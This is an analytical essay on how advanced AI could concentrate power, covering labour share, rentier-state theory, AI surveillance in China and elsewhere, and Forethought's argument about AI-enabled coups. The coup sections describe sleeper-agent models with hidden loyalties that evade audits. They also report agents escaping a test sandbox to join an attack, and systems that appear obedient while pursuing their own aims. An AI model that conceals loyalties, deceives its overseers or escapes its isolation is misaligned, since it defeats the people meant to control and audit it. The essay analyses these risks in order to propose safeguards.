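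Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks people will keep paying for human work because a human did it. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, his reply to the essay, points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent did two centuries later, and that the rest found jobs nobody could have foreseen. In the task model, a taste for human company and art would reserve some tasks for people even if machines could do them better. But the displaced farmhands moved into work that machines couldn't yet do, whereas the new jobs would depend on customers preferring a human. Many of those customers would own capital. A singer with three hundred rich patrons may live well but have little leverage, because they can manage without her.

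Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, grants that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds the premises hard to believe. In *Dos Capital*, he asks why AI systems that outperform people at everything would leave people owning the capital, or why anyone would respect today's property claims on such a scale. Thompson shares his doubt about property law. If they are right, shares in an AI company offer less protection than they seem to, and everyone would have to rely on whoever controlled the AI.

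### What has happened to pay so far

Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for more than a century, but Barr reported a record low of 52.8 per cent for 2026. The figures may differ because they are based on different measures. Statisticians disagree, for example, about how to count the income of the self-employed.

When workers' share falls to that level from 62.5 per cent, the middle of Barr's earlier range, the average wage falls only if output per worker grows by less than about 18 per cent over the same period. American output per worker has grown by considerably more than that since the share began to decline in 2001, so average pay has risen. The worked example also combines rising pay with a shrinking share, but the American change has been much smaller and has happened mostly without AI.

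The steep drop in the labour share over the past year is weak evidence that AI has replaced workers. When a chip company's profits multiply, labour's share of national income falls even if nobody loses a job. The evidence would be stronger if jobs that AI can do fell behind similar jobs that it can't, among people of the same age in the same kind of firm. Even that comparison could miss an important effect, because a worker who keeps her job may lose the ability to demand a raise once her employer has an alternative.

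### Why governments need their people

Much the same reasoning applies to the state. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. People can act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Governments also depend on people's taxes, work and military service, which gives them reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. For instance, armies and factories needed people who could read, which gave even autocrats a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in schools helped lead to democracy about two generations later.

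Suppose two rulers each collect 100 units of revenue a year and spend 50 on soldiers, police and officials. The first gets 80 units from taxing people's work, and the second gets 10. Each gets the rest from mines that a few foreign contractors run. If the whole domestic workforce goes on strike, the first ruler's revenue falls to 20, which leaves him 30 units a year short of what he spends. A reserve of 15 units would cover that gap for six months. The second ruler still collects 90 units, so he can keep paying his soldiers, police and officials for as long as the strike lasts.

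Suppose the strikers want an elected parliament, which would take 30 units of spending a year out of either ruler's control. The first ruler has reason to agree because he would recover 80 units, but the second would recover only 10, so he refuses.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago built on an essay by Rudolf Laine to apply this reasoning to AI. A rentier state lives on income, such as oil revenue, that doesn't depend on taxing its people's work. Drago argues that AI that replaces workers would put many governments and companies in that position, and that they would stop investing in people because people no longer brought in money. In a later series, *Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that this outcome isn't inevitable and call for keeping people economically useful and strengthening democratic institutions.

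The number of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office also matters. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues call this group the winning coalition and built a theory around its size. For example, a ruler with 100 units to spend could divide the money among his supporters or build clinics worth 2 units to every person in the country. With 20 supporters, each would get 5 units in cash, so they prefer the cash. With 1,000 supporters, each would get 0.1, so they prefer the clinics. The preference switches at 50 supporters, where each would get 2 units in cash, the same as the clinics are worth to them.

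If the ruler taxes work, healthier workers also pay more tax. Say the clinics bring back 60 of the 100 units, which he can share out. Each of his W supporters gets 2 + 60/W units if he builds clinics and 100/W if he hands out cash, so they prefer clinics when there are more than 20 of them. A ruler with 30 supporters therefore builds the clinics if his income comes from taxes and hands out cash if it comes from oil. AI could replace the taxes as a source of income, and it could reduce the number of supporters he needs by doing the work of officers and officials.

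A government that needs little tax revenue can still depend on its workers, as Iran's did in 1978. The shah's government lived largely on oil revenue, but strikes by oil workers cut off exports and helped to bring him down. A small workforce has great leverage if it runs the source of a government's money. A state that lived on revenue from AI would be similarly vulnerable to strikes at its power stations and data centres for as long as people ran them.

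AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because an oilfield can't move abroad. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, explain that rulers make concessions to those who can withhold revenue, for example by taking a business overseas. Trammell and Patel expect AI capital to be very mobile once it no longer needs local workers. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might therefore neglect its citizens while bargaining carefully with the companies' owners, so business would have more power than in a typical oil state.

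Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a plot. A government that kept human staff and soldiers could fall behind rivals that automated theirs, and so would come under pressure to do the same. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who could still vote and strike might slow automation down long before it was complete, as dockworkers have done in some ports.

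### What oil states show

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. He found at least limited support for three explanations: oil lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say; it pays for police and soldiers; and it makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually come with wealth.

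The first two would carry over to AI fairly directly, but the third might not, because a country could become highly educated before it automates.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected to judging oil's effects by comparing countries with one another. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and differences in how countries are governed may be due to religion, colonial history or something nobody has measured. A country with weak institutions may also come to depend on oil because it fails to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore gathered data for 1800 to 2006 and used fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each country with its own past. Andersen and Ross, who wrote a reply, report that Haber and Menaldo found no evidence that oil fuels authoritarianism.

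This is a serious challenge, because comparing a country with its own past controls for any trait that stays the same. But an average over two centuries can hide an effect that existed for only part of that time. Foreign companies ran much of the world's oil industry until the 1970s, when many governments took it over. Before then, an oil discovery might have enriched shareholders in London or New York more than it did the local ruler.

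Wiens and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether dependence on resources affects a country's chances of becoming a democracy or of remaining one. They used data from 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, in which autocracies became democracies 121 times and democracies became autocracies 72 times. Greater dependence made an autocracy less likely to become democratic, and the effect built up over the years. It had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. Their statistical model assumes that a country's lasting unmeasured traits are unrelated to its oil. Haber and Menaldo criticised this assumption in earlier work, so the finding about autocracies is open to the same doubt.

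Some oil states don't fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that their dictatorships were more likely to democratise. One possible reason is that oil can pay for schools and pensions without heavy taxes on landowners, who then have less to fear from elections. Income from AI might make redistribution easier in the same way. Autocrats also use the money differently. Oman's sultan spent oil revenue on clinics and schools, while Equatorial Guinea's president, with about as much resource income per person, left most of his people in poverty.

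Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Wiens and colleagues list it with Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States as democracies whose institutions could already monitor their governments when they found large amounts of oil. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. Norway also still taxes its people's work heavily and employs them in its ministries and army. Its experience shows that a democracy can handle a very large windfall, but is much weaker evidence about a democracy that no longer needs its people's work.

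The oil evidence is fairly reassuring for established democracies. Ross's original comparison gives some reason to worry, but Haber and Menaldo's result does not, and Wiens and colleagues find the danger only in autocracies. However, V-Dem estimates that about three-quarters of the world's people live in autocracies. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the main harm could be that many of them lose a chance at democracy.

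### Do votes depend on being useful?

Democracies already protect many people who produce little. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and rarely serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits, because pensioners vote. Under the theory described earlier, an elected leader needs a coalition of millions because the constitution requires it, and AI doesn't change that requirement. Courts also enforce the rights of people who have no economic value to the state.

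This is the best reason to doubt the strongest form of the intelligence curse. Still, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and would object if the government stopped paying pensions. If nobody's work mattered, there would be no workers with the leverage to defend everyone else. A vote also counts only if officials report it honestly and soldiers refuse to help a losing candidate stay in power, and AI systems could take over those jobs.

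Trammell and Patel discuss the theory that democracy spread because industry gave large numbers of workers the power to organise, and that it could retreat once they lost that power. They reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy. If technology gives many people the means to do great damage, rulers may have to listen to them. They hope to find a form of this power that would earn people a say without letting them destroy the world. It is hard to imagine one. A government whose citizens could make a virus would have a strong reason to watch them all closely. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that people's share of the capacity for violence would shrink along with their share of capital.

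Voters have more leverage before any of this happens, while governments still need them and they can use their votes to decide who owns AI and who pays tax on it. How well they can use that leverage depends on how much influence the rich already have. Krugman expects AI to do more harm in the United States than in a country with more equal politics, unless the harm itself provokes a backlash. Norway's parliament set the rules for oil before anyone in the country had made a fortune from it, whereas American voters would be setting the rules for AI after its owners had become some of the richest people in the world.

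## Does AI make authoritarian governments harder to remove?

An authoritarian ruler may lose office because a crowd fills the capital, officers mount a coup, or the police refuse to shoot protesters. To stop a crowd from forming, he has to know who is organising it. This has always required informers, censors and police officers, any of whom may turn against him. AI could help him learn more about the public while relying on fewer people.

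### What an autocrat gains

If each of a country's 10 million people sends 50 messages a day and a secret policeman can read 2,000, reading everything would take 250,000 policemen. A government without AI therefore reads a small sample and relies on informers to tell it where to look. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that even the KGB, the Soviet secret police, lacked the staff to read millions of reports every day. Software removes the need for most of this staff. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) argued that AI lets rulers watch more people with far fewer resources, and that people who assume the state is watching change their behaviour without force.

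Rulers also distrust the people who do the watching. The essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) describes how dictators promote loyal but mediocre subordinates, because the most capable general is also the one best placed to mount a coup. This leaves the state bad at handling crises. AI could monitor these subordinates or do their jobs.

China has tried monitoring its officials with an AI system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. A ruler who wants to use AI to discipline officials still depends on them to keep it running.

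### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI works comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself from quarter to quarter.

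When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 incidents (one standard deviation), purchases rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract (0.2 of a standard deviation) in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly in the quarters before the unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest causes police to buy facial recognition, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for its police. Thunderstorms can affect whether a protest goes ahead, but they give the police no other obvious reason to buy the technology. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measures, the conditions that best predicted unrest in one place, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted by these conditions also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 of a standard deviation. The procedure splits the data at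 random, and the median effect across 100 such splits was 0.24, close to the figure from the simple comparison. This lower estimate still supports the claim that unrest causes purchases.

Whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder to establish, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest the same protest-friendly weather produced in prefectures with more and less AI. Where the police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller, with a margin of error running from almost no reduction to about half. The reduction was more than half where police had bought many high-resolution cameras along with the AI, but cameras alone made no difference.

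The police chose where to buy facial recognition, and a force that buys it may also become harsher in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several other explanations like this. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably isn't due to some prefectures being richer or better run. Police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders didn't explain it either. Police departments that bought the AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This fits the idea that a ruler with AI needs fewer officers on the street.

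The contracts also helped the firms. A company that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, a rise of 49 per cent, with about half of them for commercial customers. It also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than a similar firm whose first contract came from another part of the government. Firms without contracts didn't appear to suffer. Spending on repression helped fund innovation, and the resulting products could make repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues think this loop could sustain both an autocracy and its AI industry, but they do not claim that either depends mainly on it in China today.

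The study covers one technology in one country, and its data end before ChatGPT appeared. It also measures local unrest, much of which never threatened the government. If villagers stop protesting about unpaid wages, local officials' jobs become easier, but those protests were not going to bring down the Communist Party.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests nationally, has recorded more and more incidents even as surveillance has deepened. This rise is compatible with the study's finding, because AI may have prevented some protests while land seizures, unpaid wages and pollution gave people reasons for many more.

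### Language models in censorship and policing

By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for human censors to follow. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned to AI that scans text, photos and videos as people post them, so censors can block a post before it spreads. Private companies do much of this work. The Journal of Democracy's *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) describes how the Chinese Communist Party hires corporations to watch online opinion and spot trouble early.

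Older censorship filters searched for forbidden words, and people got around them with puns and coded language. A language model can judge what a sentence means, so these tricks are less useful against it. But it needs examples of dissent to learn from, and frightened people write very few. One political scientist calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, AI was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and adding more data did not easily fix the problem.

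Today's language models may have less of this problem, because they learn from text written all over the world, including places where people complain freely about their governments. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), also in the Journal of Democracy, argues that autocracies gain from collecting data in democracies. A Chinese censor's model could learn about protest from French newspapers, but it wouldn't learn from them how people are mocking a local party secretary this week.

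A government can also control what a language model tells its users. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model follows official policy on Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A fluent answer that leaves out facts is harder to recognize as censorship than a blocked web page, because it gives no sign that anything is missing.

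Much of the AI that police are known to use is older than this. Bernard describes a comparison of six systems in democracies and autocracies, including an American network of number-plate readers, and stresses that language models are far from the only worrying systems. The clearest recent cases from Russia involve cameras. In June 2026 a court sentenced a 15-year-old girl to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the late opposition leader's name, "Navalny", on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism police were monitoring. Police also used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner who had written "No to War" on buildings, and he received three years of restricted freedom. Both cases come from Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026).

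### False alarms and missed threats

The police in those cases were looking for someone who had already acted, which is much easier than predicting who will act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for finding dissidents forces a government to trade off flagging innocent people against missing real opponents. Flagging people more readily catches more organisers but also more innocent people.

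If 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising against the government, a system that correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else will flag 990 organisers and 99,990 other people. Only about one in 102 of those flagged is an organiser. The government can change the threshold for flagging someone. This table illustrates the effect, using invented rates in every row except the second.

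| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Organisers caught | Organisers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,950 | 999 | 1 |
| 1% | 99,990 | 990 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 800 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian list several problems that false alarms cause. The police get more useless leads than they can handle, innocent people resent their treatment, and everyone learns that obedience doesn't guarantee safety. They conclude that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of false alarms.

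The arithmetic is right, but an autocrat may tolerate the false positives. If checking each flagged person takes an officer a day, about 420 officers could check all 101,000 in a year, and a country of 10 million could easily employ that many. An organiser also has a 99 per cent chance of being flagged, while everyone else has a 1 per cent chance, so frightened citizens still have a strong reason to stay at home.

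A second test helps even more. If the government retests everyone it has flagged, with equal accuracy but using different information, such as their private messages instead of their movements, about 1,000 innocent people and 980 organisers remain, so nearly half of those still flagged are guilty. Language models could make this affordable, because they can read a hundred thousand people's messages without a hundred thousand days of police work. But the two tests have to make different mistakes. If a man looks suspicious on both because his brother is an organiser, the second test won't clear him.

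Bad information is a harder problem to solve than rare events. Organisers who learn that the police track phones leave theirs at home. Local officials hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on what their superiors want to hear. Surveillance companies overstate how well their systems work. A ruler can therefore have a system that scored 99 per cent in a demonstration without knowing how well it works in practice.

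China's pandemic health codes, which rated each person green, yellow or red, show how digital control can lose public trust. A red code sent people into quarantine with no explanation and no workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people across the country protested against the lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper to avoid using forbidden words, and the government lifted most restrictions on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian see a cycle of tightening and sudden loosening. But the protesters' main grievance was the lockdowns, which would have been unpopular even if the codes had been perfectly accurate. The government also stayed in power and later detained some of the protesters.

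Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that looking for a known person avoids most of these difficulties. If 500 people walked past a bus stop on the day someone wrote on it, a 99 per cent accurate system would flag the writer and about five others, few enough for the police to interview. This makes AI more useful for punishing a protest than for preventing one, although people who expect punishment may never protest.

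### Seeing is not enforcing

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but leaves them dependent on people to carry out their orders, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. A list of 1,000 protest organisers is most useful the night before the protest, when a few thousand reliable officers can arrest them. Once a million people are in the streets, the ruler needs large numbers of men willing to shoot.

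Iran's government responded to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, and the government survived because enough armed men obeyed its orders. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

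Lian's argument would no longer hold if automated enforcement could replace those men. Computers can already impose some punishments, such as freezing a bank account, canceling a train ticket or turning a health code red, without an officer having to hurt anyone. Such measures work best on people who expect to need the account or the ticket, and much less well on a crowd that has already decided to risk being shot.

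Physical force is harder to automate than surveillance, but Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* expects AI to automate both. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a new ruler could eventually replace even loyal supporters with AI. Many past dictatorships ended when troops refused to fire, and armed machines that could clear a square without soldiers would remove that danger. But a machine that can hold off a crowd for an afternoon can't necessarily occupy a country, and until machines can do both, a regime will still depend on soldiers who could refuse to help.

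Replacing soldiers and clerks with machines would also make the ruler depend on the engineers who maintain the machines. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. A ruler can't easily check the engineers' work, so one who had made a deal with a rival could delay a warning by a few hours or let a camera feed fail at the right moment. Russia already treats its technical workers as indispensable. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

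A ruler may benefit from depending on a few engineers instead of many soldiers. It is far easier to pay and watch 500 engineers than 50,000 soldiers, and the engineers will have fewer relatives and neighbours in any crowd of protesters. Under the winning-coalition theory, a ruler who relies on so few supporters has even less reason to spend money on everyone else, especially if he doesn't need their taxes. But each engineer can do more damage than a soldier, so coups might become less frequent but easier for a very small group to carry out.

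### Who buys surveillance, and who sells it

Eleven African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance by March 2026, according to a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network that Bencherif reports. Nigeria alone had spent more than $470 million, or about $2 per person. Governments usually say the cameras are for fighting crime. The researchers found little evidence that crime had fallen, and they found cameras clustered in areas where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place. Those areas may also be busy city centres, where any government would put cameras. Spending is a poor measure of repression, since a control room without trained staff or reliable electricity may do little.

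Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of this equipment, and Israeli firms sold much of the rest. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2019 that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian governments as part of its foreign policy. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms, some of which had developed their products with the help of Chinese police contracts. The trade has since extended to language models. In June 2026 an executive at Sberbank, a large Russian bank, said it was offering countries in the Global South AI models that respect "local values". Global Voices thinks Russia is unlikely to become a supplier to autocracies around the world, because the lawmakers who write its AI rules understand the technology poorly. It also cites an IT expert who says Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones. Anyone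 can download and modify Chinese models for free.

Carrozza and colleagues think these exports matter most in countries that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. China spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI. A government without such networks could never have watched its whole population, but now it can buy many of the tools as a package. Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Indonesia and Myanmar's military government have all shown interest. If this is right, AI differs from oil, which seems to do its political harm mainly in existing autocracies. But the argument comes from the start of a three-year research project and hasn't yet been tested statistically. A government that buys cameras would also still lack the neighbourhood committees, so it may be able to see a great deal without being able to act on much of it.

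### Limits on exports

Western governments have tried to restrict this trade. In 2019 the United States, citing repression in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, began requiring American suppliers to get a licence before selling to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime. European Union rules from 2021 let member governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that the buyer may use for repression.

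There is little evidence on whether these limits have reduced repression anywhere, and their design gives reason to doubt that they have done so by much. The American list restricts Hikvision's purchases but not its sales, so it may make the cameras worse or more expensive without keeping them out of Lagos. The European rules bind European sellers, so a government that a German firm turns away can buy from a Chinese one. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow governments that lost a supplier and find out whether they went without, paid more or switched to another.

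Limits are more effective when the seller keeps running the product after the sale. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of the American AI company Anthropic, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June. A government running its ministries on those models would have lost access immediately. The United Arab Emirates, which plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years, has accepted a similar risk, because American companies will operate its largest AI data centre. An autocrat who wants to avoid that risk can run an open-weight Chinese model on his own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off, but the system will be less capable.

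## Could executives or officials in a democracy use AI to escape the checks on them?

A president who loses an election can stay in office only with the help of officials and soldiers. In an established democracy most of them would refuse, and some would report the request. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that advanced AI could make that help unnecessary. They call the danger an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by using AI systems to do work that once needed many willing people.

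### The coup argument

Every extra accomplice makes a plot more likely to fail. If each has a 2 per cent chance of going to the authorities, a plot that needs n people stays secret with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is 90 per cent for 5 people and less than 2 per cent for 200. Real plotters still need accomplices, but they do better than this because they recruit people they trust.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Forethought accepts that such AI is far beyond the systems of 2025. Some versions of the argument also depend on robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, though robots still can't match people at most physical work.

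Forethought's researchers think three things would make a coup more likely, one of which is that an army or ministry might come to run on AI systems that obey a single leader. The builders of a military AI have to decide what it should do when the head of state gives an order that may be illegal. It is awkward to argue that machines should sometimes refuse a commander-in-chief, who has a legitimate claim to obedience, and in a war a government may deploy the system before anyone has settled the question.

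An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the institution it publicly serves. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and producing it takes a lot of skilled work. A company head who wanted it would therefore have to tell engineers, but might not have to tell anyone if AI did the engineering.

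The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials can use far stronger systems than anyone else. Developers already use new models internally for months before they release them. If automated research sped up progress, those months could produce a very large gap in ability. Even without robot soldiers, a leader with exclusive access could use superior advice on law, propaganda and political strategy to gradually weaken courts and opponents.

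### How likely is a coup?

Forethought calls the risk significant if nobody acts and thinks that safeguards could make it very low. Putting a number on it means multiplying several guesses. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI becomes capable enough within some period, a 20 per cent chance that someone then gains the necessary control over it, a 10 per cent chance that this person attempts a coup, and a 50 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of a successful coup is then 0.5 per cent. Guesses of 80, 50, 30 and 70 per cent, none of them obviously absurd, give 8.4 per cent, about seventeen times as much. The 18 per cent that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for catastrophic harm from power centralisation covers much more than coups, so it can't settle which estimate is better.

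The historical record supports the lower figure, since mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted coup. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is right, the record depends on armies being made up of humans, and it is little evidence that coups would stay rare with an army of machines.

Expectations matter because officers want to end up on the winning side. If an officer who joins a coup gains one unit when it succeeds and loses nine when it fails, he will join only if he thinks it has more than a 90 per cent chance of success. In a country with no recent coups, hardly anyone would think so, and the plot would fail for lack of recruits. In February 1981, Spanish officers stormed parliament and sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, but most of the army stayed loyal, and the attempt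 collapsed after the king condemned it on television.

Machines would not weigh the odds in this way, and a plotter might need to control only a few battalions of them. But provincial governors, bankers, foreign governments and the people who run power stations would still ask themselves who was going to win. Forethought replies that AI could also replace striking workers. That would require automating much of the economy, which is much harder than automating a few battalions, so a coup before then would still depend on many people accepting it.

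Another reason for doubt is that several companies have similar models, and none has kept a technical lead for long. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. But its researchers expect the number of leading projects to fall, because training costs are rising and a government might merge the projects into one for security. Rivalry between companies also does little to stop a head of state who already commands the army's robots, since he needs an advantage over his own parliament rather than over AI companies.

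A plotter would also have to trust the AI with his life. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working in isolation on a test, and nobody planning a coup would want to rely on agents like these. Forethought accepts that obviously unreliable systems would deter plotters. Its researchers worry more about a system that appears obedient while pursuing its own aims, because someone might use it to seize power and then lose that power to the AI. An overconfident leader could make this mistake, and leaders who attempt coups tend not to be cautious.

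### Safeguards

To prevent AI from becoming loyal to one leader, Forethought proposes that developers publish rules requiring their models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Governments would add a rule that no one person may direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long documents on how their models should behave. In its document, Anthropic instructs its AI model, Claude, never to help a group seize illegitimate control of society. Such documents matter most when they also bind the models that governments use, but developers often give governments looser terms than the public gets.

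Independent audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. A model with a hidden loyalty could behave perfectly except in response to a rare cue, so asking it many questions isn't enough. If one prompt in a billion contained the cue, a million random tests would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code too. The US defence department and cloud companies already test each new version of Claude before the military uses it, by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with those of people and other models. These tests can show that a model is unreliable, but probably not that somebody has deliberately corrupted it. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, though it is voluntary.

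To prevent exclusive access, Forethought recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several independent groups and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. The Pentagon already has several suppliers, but having more suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of delivering a system with a hidden loyalty, that chance is 5 per cent with one supplier and about 18.5 per cent with four. A single compromised supplier out of four would control only a quarter of the systems, but the military is safer only if the other three quarters would resist.

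Whistleblowers can report what auditors miss. Since January 2026, a California law written by state senator Scott Wiener has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. The legislature had mass casualties and enormous losses in mind, so an engineer who noticed that a model favoured the chief executive couldn't be sure the law covered her. Such protection also works only while companies employ human engineers.

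An already powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this but thinks some would be hard to remove alone, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. It is best to adopt safeguards before anyone knows who would benefit from not having them.

### What AI companies bought in the 2026 elections

Executives can also escape checks legally, by influencing the politicians who would impose them. In the November 2026 US midterms, two groups of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, wanted stricter rules. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million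 and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85 per cent), with two still undecided at the time of the count, while Public First's won 10 of 17 (59 per cent). The difference is poor evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of the groups' filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (The Intercept, 2026). Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

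The two networks concentrated on one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for Congress. They spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. He lost in June, even though his side spent more. Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating him, while Public First spent $15 million to help him by NDTV Profit's slightly higher count. Nobody can tell from one race whether the attacks worked, but other legislators will have noticed that writing an AI bill can lead opponents to spend millions of dollars against them.

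Elsewhere the industry's spending achieved little. Its biggest bet of the general election, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians who side with the donors have to face those voters at elections.

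Donors may get more value from blocking laws than from passing them, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can stop one. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company among many other businesses, outspent the AI groups. He spent more than $445 million on the elections, about eight times as much as Leading the Future.

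One of the more effective checks came from OpenAI's employees. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he backed out after they objected strongly. An executive whose staff were mostly AI agents would have had fewer people around to object.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The state can also pressure companies. The clearest case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began.

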